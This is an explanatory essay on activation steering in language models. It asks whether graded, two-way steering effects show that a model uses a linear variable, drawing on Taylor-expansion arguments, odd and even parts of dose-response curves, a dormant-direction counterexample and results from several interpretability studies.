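# Does steering a model in both directions show that it uses a linear variable?

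## What is a steering vector, and what would it mean for a model to use a variable?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording its prompt. While the model processes a text, a researcher adds a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers it computes internally. This can turn a friendly film review hostile or replace "king" with "queen". Often, adding the vector produces more of a behaviour, subtracting it produces less, and adding a larger multiple has a larger effect. Some researchers conclude from such results that the model itself keeps a quantity along that direction and computes with it. Whether this follows depends on what steering does to a model and on what "computes with it" means.

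### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which revises them, and the model uses the final version to compute a probability for every possible next token. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation, written h below. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

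In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an output from the activation it receives and adds that output to the activation rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers, unless one of them cancels it. A vector that a researcher adds therefore enters the sum in the same way as a layer's output.

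The individual entries of h have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So interpretability researchers mostly study directions. A direction is a unit vector u in activation space, and the dot product u·h is the activation's component along it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

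This architecture doesn't guarantee that any direction has a meaning. The linear representation hypothesis is that many do, because models store concepts, such as the language of a text or the sex of the person it describes, as directions. The hypothesis grew out of work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, compared with five in total up to the end of 2022. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as steering.

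The linear representation hypothesis covers several ideas, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses. The strong form, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has known counterexamples, while the weaker claim that some features are directions is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name one model, layer, feature and set of inputs.

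Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give the best-known formal version in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They distinguish three senses in which a concept might be linear: the differences between matched pairs all point the same way (subspace), a linear formula predicts the concept from the activation (measurement), and adding a vector changes the concept without changing others (intervention). They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the three are connected at the model's last layer.

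At that layer, the model scores each candidate word by the dot product of h with a fixed vector γ(word), so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal h·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). Suppose that for all pairs of words differing only in sex, these differences point along one shared direction g. Suppose also that a vector v has a positive dot product with g, and a dot product of zero with the corresponding direction for every concept that can vary independently of sex, such as capitalisation. Adding cv to h then changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by c times a positive number, and does not change the log-odds of "King" over "king". Since c can be positive or negative, these assumptions mathematically guarantee that the effect is graded, two-way and selective.

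Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king" with no edit, "Queen" at strength 0.1, and "queen" from 0.2 upwards. Of the 27 concepts they examined, only the relation between a thing and its parts seemed to lack a shared direction.

The proof covers only the last layer, and Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate ones. But the experiments Lee and colleagues survey tend to find steering most effective in the middle of the network. After the last layer, the model only has to compare its output with the word vectors, so there is little left to ask about how the model uses the direction. When the vector is added in the middle, many nonlinear layers follow, and what they do with it is an open empirical question. Steering one concept can also affect others. A space of d dimensions holds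 at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that tracks more than d independent concepts must let some directions overlap, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, and pushing along one direction then also pushes along those that overlap with it.

### Adding, ablating and patching

The most common steering vector is a difference of means, which is the average activation on texts with a property minus the average on texts without it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, takes the dot product of an activation with this vector to measure how strongly a concept is present, and adds a multiple of the vector to the activation to steer the model.

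In a hypothetical model whose activations have only two entries, two friendly film reviews produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 3) at some layer, and two hostile ones produce (1, 1) and (3, −1). The means are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so the difference of means is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The projections onto u are 6.4 and 6.0 for the friendly reviews and 1.4 and 1.0 for the hostile ones.

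Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α is the strength. A new text with activation (2, 1) has a reading of 2.0. Setting α = 1 changes the activation to (5, 5), with a reading of 7.0, and α = −1 changes it to (−1, −3), with a reading of −3.0. The reading always changes by 5α because of the arithmetic, so only the model's behaviour is an experimental result. A plot of that behaviour against α is a dose-response curve, and if the behaviour rises for positive α and falls for negative α, the steering is two-way. The reading of −3.0 is well below those of all four reviews, so the edited activation may be outside the natural range, the set of activations that real inputs produce.

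Ablation removes the component of h along a direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) gives the usual formula, which in this notation replaces h with h − u(u·h). The new text's (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), so its reading is zero. A variant sets the component to another constant, such as its average over many texts.

Activation patching replaces an activation, or just its component along u, with the value from a run on another input. Patching the friendly review's reading of 6.4 into the new text moves the activation from (2, 1) to (4.64, 4.52) and leaves its component perpendicular to u unchanged. The size of the edit comes from the other input, whereas in steering the researcher chooses it.

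| Edit | Reading, new text | Reading, friendly review (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Add v | 7.0 | 11.4 |
| Subtract v | −3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ablate u | 0 | 0 |
| Patch in the other text's reading | 6.4 | 2.0 |

Subtracting v lowers both readings but leaves the gap of 4.4 between the texts intact, so a later layer that reads along u still receives a different number for each text. Ablation removes the variable by closing that gap. If a behaviour weakens when someone subtracts v, the model may depend on differences along u, or a large push in that direction may suppress the behaviour for some other reason.

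An early study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), applied all three edits to a sentiment direction in small GPT-2 and Pythia models. Adding increasingly negative multiples of the direction made completions of a strongly positive film review increasingly negative, and the text stayed coherent. Ablating it removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy in classifying real reviews. Patching along the difference of means, at the best layer, reversed the predicted sentiment in 82% of the simple template reviews but only 17% of real ones, while a random direction reversed almost none. The authors were wary of the addition result because adding a vector might push activations outside their usual distribution, but they trusted the result partly because the patching results agreed with it.

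### Four claims about a direction

Papers on steering often slide between claims of quite different strength. In rising order:

1. The direction is readable: a property of the text shows up in the reading along it.
2. The direction steers: moving activations along it changes behaviour.
3. The effect is specific: it comes from this direction, where another vector of the same length would not produce it, and it changes the target behaviour without dragging others along.
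4. The direction is a used variable: in normal runs, later computation reads it and treats its value according to its meaning.

A direction can predict a property accurately and still fail to steer the model. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, trained a linear probe (a formula that predicts a property from an activation) on a robot-control model to estimate how much of a task remained. Its estimates were accurate, with an R² of 0.95. They then shifted the activation at the first layer so that the probe's estimate matched a later point in the task. The estimates from probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not move towards those it would have taken later in the task. The first probe's estimate also hardly changed when the instruction named a different object, so it was probably relying on the camera images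 alone. The experiment is therefore evidence against the model using that direction, but the model may still track progress in some other way. In a medical setting, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) similarly reports essentially no correlation, case by case, between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering.

Steering can also work where decoding fails, so each claim in the list does not always imply the one before. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as translation without instructions. Some steered the model with over 90% accuracy even though the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to intermediate activations, did not recover the right answer at any layer. A trained probe might have done better, since the logit lens involves no training.

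Showing that a steering effect is specific to one vector requires separate controls. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.82 in a Llama model, while four comparison vectors of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the target vector had an effect of 0.54, but three comparison vectors had larger effects, from 0.61 to 0.67. Without the comparison vectors, both models would have looked like successes. Even for Llama, the paper does not conclude that steering writes a value into the model's state.

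Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to give three criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. As an example of misrepresentation, suppose a model wrongly encodes "waltzes" as a verb in "John danced waltzes across the room". Later processing should then go wrong in a way that suits a verb, for instance by judging the sentence ungrammatical. A model therefore uses a variable when a quantity varies with the input in normal runs, and later computation reads that quantity and treats it as standing for the property, even when its value is wrong.

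Some researchers use a weaker standard. Lee and colleagues also separate forming a representation from using it, but they say a model uses a linearly readable feature if a specified intervention on it produces the corresponding change in output. They count adding a concept vector as such an intervention, so a readable direction that steers the output in the right way would qualify. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) go further and hold that steering methods meet the criteria for causal interventions because they target specific causal variables and have predictable downstream effects. This assumes the point in dispute, because adding a vector intervenes on the activation but intervenes on a variable only if there is one there.

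The critics accept interventions as evidence but object that people conclude too much from them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An edit can show that a component matters to a behaviour and still be consistent with several accounts of what the component does. Different kinds of evidence also do not automatically combine into a stronger case. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a cue in the prompt changed models' decisions and left a trace that the researchers could recover from the activations, but no method produced evidence of sensitivity to the cue that survived that method's control.

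Few researchers now accept that a model uses a variable just because the variable can be read from its activations. They disagree about whether steering, or steering with a specific effect, shows use, and people are most often tempted to conclude that it does when the effect is two-way and graded. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request. A successful intervention supports the claim that editing activations at that place changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not the claim that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism. For a steering direction to count as a used variable, the reading along it would also have to differ between the requests the unedited model refuses and those it answers, and later layers would have to turn that difference into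 the refusal.

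## Why does a two-way, graded effect look like evidence, and what does it exclude?

When steering is two-way and graded, it is natural to think that the vector adjusts a variable the model already has. Xu (2026) draws this conclusion about explaining things by analogy in *From Geometry to Behavior*. Xu steered seven instruction-tuned models using the difference of means between prompts that ask for an analogy and prompts that ask for a literal explanation. Another language model rated each response from 1 to 5 for analogy quality, fluency and following the instruction, and Xu combined the ratings into an overall score.

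In Gemma-2-9B-IT, adding the vector to literal prompts at strength 1 raised analogy quality from 2.74 to 3.53 and the overall score from 3.22 to 3.94. Subtracting it at strengths of 0.5 and 1 from prompts that naturally elicit analogies lowered analogy quality from 3.22 to 2.41. Random vectors of the same length left the overall score at about 3.22 at strengths from 0 to 2. Xu concludes that the direction is "a continuous bidirectional dial rather than a one-sided trigger", and treats the success of steering as a measure of how far training has connected the direction to the output.

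Ostermann and colleagues view steering as a causal intervention. They base this view on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a network. Their view requires only approximate or local linearity, provided that adding a vector has predictable effects, so not every concept has to be a direction.

A two-way, graded effect is good evidence that the edit causes the change in behaviour, just as a dose-response relation is for a drug. It is much weaker evidence that the model has a variable along that direction, because small edits along nearly any direction produce such an effect.

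### The Taylor argument

Let z be an output score, such as the log-odds of one answer over another, and treat it as a function of the activation h at the place where the researcher steers. Taylor's theorem gives, for small α,

z(h + αv) ≈ z(h) + α g·v + (α²/2) vᵀHv

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which z changes as h moves in each direction, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as h moves. The term α g·v reverses sign when α does and doubles when α doubles. The last term is the same for α and −α, and it shrinks faster as α gets smaller. Cutting α to a tenth cuts the last term to a hundredth of its size.

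So at small enough doses, steering along any direction v with g·v ≠ 0 has an effect that is proportional to the dose and reverses with its sign. A vector chosen at random has zero probability of being exactly perpendicular to g, so random directions have this effect too. The argument assumes only that the rest of the network is smooth near h, which is true of transformers apart from isolated kinks in some designs. It holds whatever h represents, and whether or not any real input moves h along v.

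Almost any network therefore has the local linearity that Ostermann and colleagues rely on. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses the same theorem to turn small fine-tuning modules into steering vectors, and the error is small when the second derivatives are small.

A straight line on a log-odds scale is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Taylor's theorem gives one at small doses without the linear representation hypothesis. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the line from that hypothesis by assuming that the model computes a concept's probability with weights parallel to the steering vector. A line that stays straight over a wide range of doses is more informative, but mainly about H, since it shows that the later layers are nearly linear along v.

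### Odd and even parts

A dose-response curve splits exactly into two parts:

- odd part = [z(α) − z(−α)] / 2
- even part = [z(α) + z(−α)] / 2 − z(0)

The odd part of the effect reverses when the dose changes sign. At small doses it equals α g·v, where g is the gradient, so a nonzero odd part shows that v is not perpendicular to g. The even part is the same for both signs. It comes from curvature and includes any effect of moving the activation a long way, regardless of direction.

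*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) provides an example of each. Raj steered four models along difference-of-means vectors, and a language model rated their free-form answers from 0 to 4. The average score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was 1.35 when Raj subtracted the vector, 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 when Raj added it. The odd part is 0.71 and the even part −0.23. For hallucination, the score was 1.86 with no steering and about 2.08 with either sign, so the odd part is near zero and the even part is about 0.22. These splits are rough because Raj chose the strength for each sign separately.

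The split also depends on the scale. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 0.90, and steering moves its log-odds by +1 or −1. The probability becomes 0.96 or 0.77. The even part is zero on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale subtraction seems to have about twice the effect of addition. A lopsided curve may therefore only mean that the behaviour was already near its ceiling.

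### How special is a steering vector?

If every direction steers a little, a good steering vector differs from the rest only in how much it steers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of g with a random unit vector averages zero and has a standard deviation of |g|/√4096, or |g|/64. If |g| = 2, a typical random unit vector changes the score by about 0.031 per unit of dose, while a unit steering vector whose cosine with g is 0.25 changes it by 0.5, or 16 times as much. A typical random vector made 16 times as long would match that effect while the linear approximation holds, and half of all random vectors would change the score in the wanted direction.

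The approximation may well fail before that, because the quadratic term grows with the square of the length. If vᵀHv is 0.01 for every unit vector involved, the changes in score are:

| Vector | Added | Subtracted | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, length 1 | +0.505 | −0.495 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Random vector, length 1 | +0.036 | −0.026 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Random vector, length 16 | +1.78 | +0.78 | 0.50 | 1.28 |

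The long random vector has the same odd part as the steering vector but fails the two-way test because its even part is much larger. The short random vector passes, but a judge scoring responses from 1 to 5 would probably miss an effect that small. So random vectors often seem to do nothing, or to do the same thing in both directions, even though each has a two-way effect at small doses.

The calculation also limits how much evidence the sign test can add. Suppose v either lies along a variable the model uses or is a random direction. Adding a little of v should raise the behaviour if the model uses that variable, but a random direction would also raise it half the time, so seeing a rise at most doubles the odds that v lies along a used variable. The fall when v is subtracted adds no further evidence, because at small doses it follows from the rise.

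In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B with a difference-of-means vector against sycophancy and scored the model's preference between two answers. Adding the vector moved the score by +4.23 and subtracting it moved the score by −3.90, which gives an odd part of about 4.07 and an even part of about 0.17. The two shifts were nearly equal and opposite, yet the vector's cosine with the measured gradient was only 0.154.

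Luo and colleagues then built artificial vectors by mixing the gradient with random directions perpendicular to it, without using a difference of means. Vectors with a cosine of 0.15 to the gradient moved the score by 3.94 on average, or 93% of the real vector's effect, so overlap with the gradient was enough to account for nearly all of that effect. However, a tenfold increase in the cosine, from 0.02 to 0.20, increased the effect only 2.5 times, so the doses were too large for the linear formula to be accurate.

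They also tried 320 random directions, each scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. The average effect was +1.12, about a quarter of the steering vector's. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so odd effects should cancel in this average, and most of the 1.12 must be even. So in this model, pushing in an arbitrary direction tended to make the score look less sycophantic.

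### A direction that no input moves

The Taylor argument is only approximate, but there is an exact counterexample. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units with the values

h = (x, 0, x)

and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is always zero, the output is x. The first unit carries the input but has no effect on the output. The third carries the input and passes it on. The second is a dormant direction: it could change the output, but no input ever moves it.

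Adding α to h₂ changes the output from x to x + 2α for every input and every α, positive or negative. Plotted against α, the change in output is a straight line with no even part, and no experiment on a language model could produce a cleaner result. Adding α to h₃, the unit the model uses to compute its output, changes the output by only α. Ranking the units by how strongly they steer the output would therefore put h₂ first, even though it is dormant.

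Makelov and colleagues warn that the choice of axes is partly arbitrary in such a small network, and that after a rotation a different direction can take the role of the one that carries the signal. But no choice of axes gives the activations a component along h₂, because every activation is a multiple of (1, 0, 1). Makelov and colleagues designed the network to show how activation patching can mislead, which is a separate problem.

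Defenders of steering can fairly reply that nobody finds steering vectors this way. A difference of means points from one group of real activations to another, so inputs vary along it, and in this network it would be a multiple of (1, 0, 1), with no component along h₂. This rules out a wholly dormant direction, but it doesn't show that the model uses the variable the researcher had in mind, because texts that differ in one property usually differ in others. Suppose one unit is active when the prompt asks for an analogy, another is active when the word "Imagine" is likely to come next, and later layers use only the second. The difference of means includes both units. It separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly and steers in both directions, but the first unit contributes nothing to the steering effect.

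Xu ran into a mild version of this problem. The output vector for "Imagine" made up about 10% of the length of the original analogy vector in Gemma, and at strength 2 the model repeated the word in a loop. After Xu removed that component, the vector worked as well as before at ordinary strengths, so this word alone does not explain the effect. Other correlated features could still contribute.

Adding a vector can have the opposite effect from the one suggested by the texts it came from. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied the outputs of single attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in three models. They found difference-of-means vectors that identify a concept well but suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B separated the two kinds of text with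 an AUC of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, yet wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the dose rose from negative to positive. Torop and colleagues searched for the strongest cases, three for each of 15 pairs of model and concept, so the result shows that such vectors exist but not how common they are.

These vectors pass any test that requires only a graded effect that reverses with the sign. They fail the requirement that the reading affect the model in a way that fits its meaning, at least if a high reading means that the concept is present. A researcher who looked only at the dose-response curve could flip the vector's sign and report a success.

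### What a two-way effect does exclude

A two-way effect excludes some explanations. The first is that the model's output is insensitive to the direction. If v were in the null space of everything that follows, adding or subtracting any amount of it would leave the output unchanged.

A two-way effect also excludes general damage as the whole explanation. A large edit can make a model incoherent, and an incoherent model may refuse less, flatter less or score worse on nearly anything. This damage should be similar for v and −v, so it contributes mainly to the even part of the effect. It can't alone explain why one sign raises a behaviour and the other lowers it from the same starting point. Effects that depend only on how far the activation has moved can't explain this alone either.

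Third, it excludes a one-sided trigger, such as a detector that responds only when its input rises above a threshold. Suppose the model is just at the threshold, and the change in behaviour is α for positive doses and zero for negative ones. The odd part of this curve is α/2, so a nonzero odd part alone does not rule out a trigger. To rule one out, both positive and negative doses have to change the behaviour from the same baseline.

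Xu's main test does not meet that condition, because it applied positive doses to literal prompts and negative doses to prompts that elicit analogies. An on-off switch could produce both results, because adding the vector would turn it on for the literal prompts and subtracting the vector would turn it off for the analogy prompts. Xu's appendix describes the negative test differently, with literal prompts and counts of words such as "like" and "imagine". Subtraction lowered the count from one or two to zero, and addition raised it to two or three. That version is better evidence against a switch because it has a single baseline, though it rests on a handful of words.

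The two-way test excludes some vectors found in real models. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested a direction for whether a gain or loss was already realised or still on paper. Subtracting it did not produce a clean reversal in the model's wagers. When asked to classify the cases directly, the model answered "realised" 14.0% of the time with no steering, 19.8% at strength +100 and 12.0% at −100. This is a small two-way effect, but accuracy stayed near chance throughout, so steering changed how often the model answered "realised" without making it better at telling the cases apart.

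### Why consistency and equal-length controls add more

The gradient differs from prompt to prompt, so a random vector may overlap positively with it on one prompt and negatively on the next. On any single prompt, a random vector would pass the symmetry test at small doses. But if the gradients on ten prompts were unrelated, it would push all ten the right way only once in 1,024 tries. Gradients in a real model are related, so the true odds are less extreme. Still, a vector that works on nearly every prompt must overlap with something the gradients share, which reflects how the model computes across contexts.

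An average curve can hide inputs that move in the opposite direction from the rest. Torop and colleagues cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which between 3% and 50% of inputs did so for some combinations of model, dataset and layer. Raj made the test harder by building sycophancy vectors from questions in one domain, either politics or language-processing research, and testing them on the other. The effect kept its intended sign in 14 of 16 conditions and was statistically clear in nine.

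Equal-length controls test whether the overlap with the gradient is larger than chance would produce. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.25 is 16 standard deviations from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The cosine of 0.154 that Luo and colleagues measured is about 11 standard deviations from zero. Something in the texts must have produced a vector that affects the output. The model may use the property itself, or the property may occur alongside something else that affects the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering works better the more closely a concept lines up with the model's output step. A vector can therefore steer well because it directly favours certain words, whatever the intermediate layers do with the concept.

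These controls vary in quality. A single random vector is a poor baseline because it can have a sizeable effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered stories towards or away from social events, the one random direction used as a control lowered the rate of those events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Averaging over many random vectors can hide such effects. Raj compared 109 steering settings, which had an average gain of 0.124, with random vectors of equal length and with vectors built after shuffling which text in each pair counted as positive. The controls averaged close to zero, but they would do so even if each had a large effect, because by symmetry half would push one way and half the other.

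The strongest of the 320 random directions that Luo and colleagues tried moved the score by 2.78, compared with 4.23 for the steering vector. Four of the 320 vectors built with shuffled labels had larger effects than the steering vector, so it missed the strict threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the steering vector, with cosines above 0.8, so this control partly compared the vector with near-copies of itself. Raj's steering vectors beat their controls, but Raj cautions that this does not make any of them the unique representation of a behaviour.

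A direction can pass both tests even if the model never uses it. If the three-unit network had another 4,093 hidden units with no effect on the output, a unit step along h₂ would change the output by 2, compared with about 0.035 for a unit step in a random direction. The step along h₂ would also have the same effect on every input. To find out that h₂ is dormant, a researcher would have to record its value while the network runs without steering.

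## What do measured dose-response curves look like?

Almost any direction gives a straight line through zero if the doses are small enough, so the informative part of a measured curve is usually where it bends. Typically the effect first grows in proportion to the dose, then more slowly, and then stops growing, while the text becomes repetitive and eventually meaningless. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) collects several measurements of this decline in quality. In one, steering in some cases worsened answers to difficult questions about as much as halving pre-training compute would.

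### A model of the decline

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure the intended effect of steering separately from the damage it does to the model's output. They steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B over a wide range of positive and negative strengths. For each question, they had two prepared answers, one showing a trait such as power-seeking and one showing its opposite, and they recorded the probability the model gave each. The preference score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and the utility score is the log-odds of their sum. Both answers are sensible, so if the model starts producing nonsense, both become less probable and the utility score falls.

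Preference changed almost linearly with steering strength at small strengths, then the curve bent and later flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides before levelling off.

To explain these curves, Xu and colleagues assume that the activations from inputs the model handles well lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that surface. A validity factor D, between 0 and 1, represents this reliability. With α for the strength, as before, their formula is

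preference(α) = (sα + β) D(α) + b

D(α) = [1 + (α − α₊)²/L₊]^(−p₊) for α ≥ 0

For negative α, D has the same form with its own constants α₋, L₋ and p₋. Here s is how strongly the vector pushes the preference, β is the contribution of the unsteered activation, and b is an offset. The constant α₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the surface, L₊ sets how far it can move from there before validity drops, and p₊ sets how steep the drop is. The formula for utility omits sα on the assumption that the vector affects utility only by reducing validity.

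Suppose that s = 1, β and b are zero, α₊ and α₋ are zero, and p is 1 for both signs, but L is 16 for positive strengths and 4 for negative ones. The preference is then:

| Size of dose | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 | −0.80 |
| 2 | +1.60 | −1.00 |
| 4 | +2.00 | −0.80 |
| 8 | +1.60 | −0.47 |

Without the decay, the entries would be ±1, ±2, ±4 and ±8. The vector pushes equally hard in both directions, but at a dose of 4, adding it has two and a half times the effect of subtracting it. So unequal effects in the two directions don't necessarily mean that the model treats the two ends of a concept differently. With p = ½, the curve would level off instead of turning back.

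For difference-of-means vectors, the formulas fitted the measured curves closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. But the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, enough to fit most smooth curves that rise and flatten. A harder test is to fit the constants on one set of questions and predict the curve for another. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, R² for preference was then between 0.75 and 0.99. In the sixth, psychopathy in Gemma, it was −0.14, worse than predicting the average at every dose. Refitting the constants on the new questions raised R² to 0.89, so the formula still described the curve, but with different constants. The formula can also fit closely when steering has little effect. For psychopathy in Gemma, the original fit had an R² of 0.97, but steering raised accuracy on the task only from 50% to 53%.

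Xu and colleagues infer the loss of validity from the same curves it is supposed to explain, without measuring the surface itself. A simpler mechanism could also flatten the ends of the curves. Most transformers rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer uses it. Once αv is much longer than h, the rescaled activation points almost exactly along v or −v whatever the prompt, and increasing α further changes very little.

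Xu and colleagues also found the three zones when they scaled up fine-tuned changes to the model's weights, which do not add one fixed vector to every activation. So the overall shape is not specific to steering vectors, let alone to vectors that lie along a variable the model uses.

### A two-way effect that needed large doses

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* steered OLMo-3.1-32B with a direction taken from a probe that predicted whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning a change in the relations between characters. One unit of dose was the standard deviation of the reading along this direction at the end of the first event in ordinary stories. The table gives the change in the percentage of social events compared with no steering, for 100 stories per condition. The last two columns give the odd and even parts of the effect.

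| Dose | Added | Subtracted | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | 8.6 | −5.0 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | 20.7 | −3.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | 29.4 | −3.3 |

After correction for testing two directions, adding and subtracting both had statistically significant effects only at doses of 16 and 32. At 8, only subtraction was significant, and at 4, both fell just short, with adjusted p-values of 0.055. Smaller doses may still have had an effect, since the odd part grows at every step and 100 stories are too few to detect a change of two percentage points. But the clear effects came from pushes many times larger than the ordinary variation along this direction. At one or two standard deviations, a typical difference between ordinary stories, the estimated effect was two percentage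 points or less.

The effect of subtraction was also running out of room. Unsteered stories contained 3.67 social events on average, and the strongest subtraction left 0.77.

Adding a random direction as a control also lowered the share of social events, by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest doses. The experiment never subtracted this direction, so we don't know whether its effect would have reversed. If strong steering in any direction makes stories less social, the comparison with no steering understates the effect of adding the probe's direction and overstates the effect of subtracting it. Compared with the random direction at a dose of 16, adding the probe's direction raised the share by 23.7 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 17.8 points. Both effects still have the intended sign, so general disturbance does not explain the result.

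The same method failed in Gemma-4-31B, although probes predicted the next event about as well as in OLMo. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, a dose of 8 lowered the share of social events by 11.7 points when added and 13.9 when subtracted, and most of the stories at that dose were degenerate. At doses of 16 and 32, every steered story was degenerate and contained no events, so both signs had the same effect. The researchers chose OLMo for the main experiment because it had responded in both directions in the pilot, and they reused the 30 pilot seeds among the main experiment's 100. The main experiment is therefore not an independent replication.

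### A readout that moved while the text did not

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) steered two reasoning models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, with vectors for mathematical concepts such as groups and rings. The doses ranged from 0.005 to 2 times the typical length of an activation, in both the positive and negative directions. Gangloff then passed the finished text through the model again without steering and measured the activations' average component along the concept vector, which Gangloff calls the readout. Because the second pass involved no steering, any change in the readout had to come from the text. Another language model compared each steered text with the unsteered version and judged which was more about the concept.

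In the larger model, on texts about a related concept, the readout followed the sign of the dose only between 0.15 and 0.55. Smaller doses had little effect, and larger ones made the text incoherent. At 0.55, steering raised the readout by 0.21 standard deviations on prompts unrelated to the concept, such as one asking how many seconds there are in a week. The judge called the two texts equally relevant in 95–98% of comparisons.

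The judge could detect the concept when it was present. When Gangloff inserted one sentence about the concept without naming it, the judge's net score rose by 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the readout rose by only 0.15. So steering had changed something in the text that the vector picks up, without making the text noticeably more about the concept. A dose-response curve of the readout alone would have made steering look successful.

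Steering had a larger effect on texts about a narrower concept that falls under the steered one. In the smaller model, adding the vector at a dose of 0.55 raised the frequency of the broader concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.33. At a dose of 0.36, both effects were smaller but went in the same directions, so steering had a graded effect on word choice both ways. The judge noticed the effect of subtracting the vector but not of adding it. Missing the addition means little, because the judge also missed sentences inserted into these texts unless they named the concept.

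At doses of 1.3 and above, subtracting a concept vector raised the concept's readout by 28 to 209 standard deviations, while adding it changed the readout by between −12 and +3. The text was incoherent at these doses, and the readouts of other concepts rose too, so a high readout no longer indicated the concept.

Gangloff's main vectors subtract the average over all the concepts. An alternative version subtracts the average activation on general mathematical texts, and these vectors share a large common component. At the extreme dose of 1.3, these alternative vectors produced strings in which 94% of the words were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Then", while random directions did not. The shared component seems to promote the style of a mathematical derivation, which would be easy to mistake for an effect of the concept at moderate doses. Gangloff also found that the main vectors,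 unlike emotion vectors, barely overlap with the directions that make the model write the concept's name.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

All these curves are averages over many inputs. Suppose the log-odds of the target answer rise by 2 per unit of dose on 60 prompts and fall by 1 on the other 40. The average is a straight line with a slope of 0.8 and no even part, although steering moves the log-odds in the wrong direction on 40% of the prompts.

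Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report this variation systematically, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets of two-choice questions about traits and opinions, and steered Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured each question's steerability by fitting a line to the log-odds of the answer showing the trait against steering strength and taking its slope. Slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, so adding the vector made the answer showing the trait less likely.

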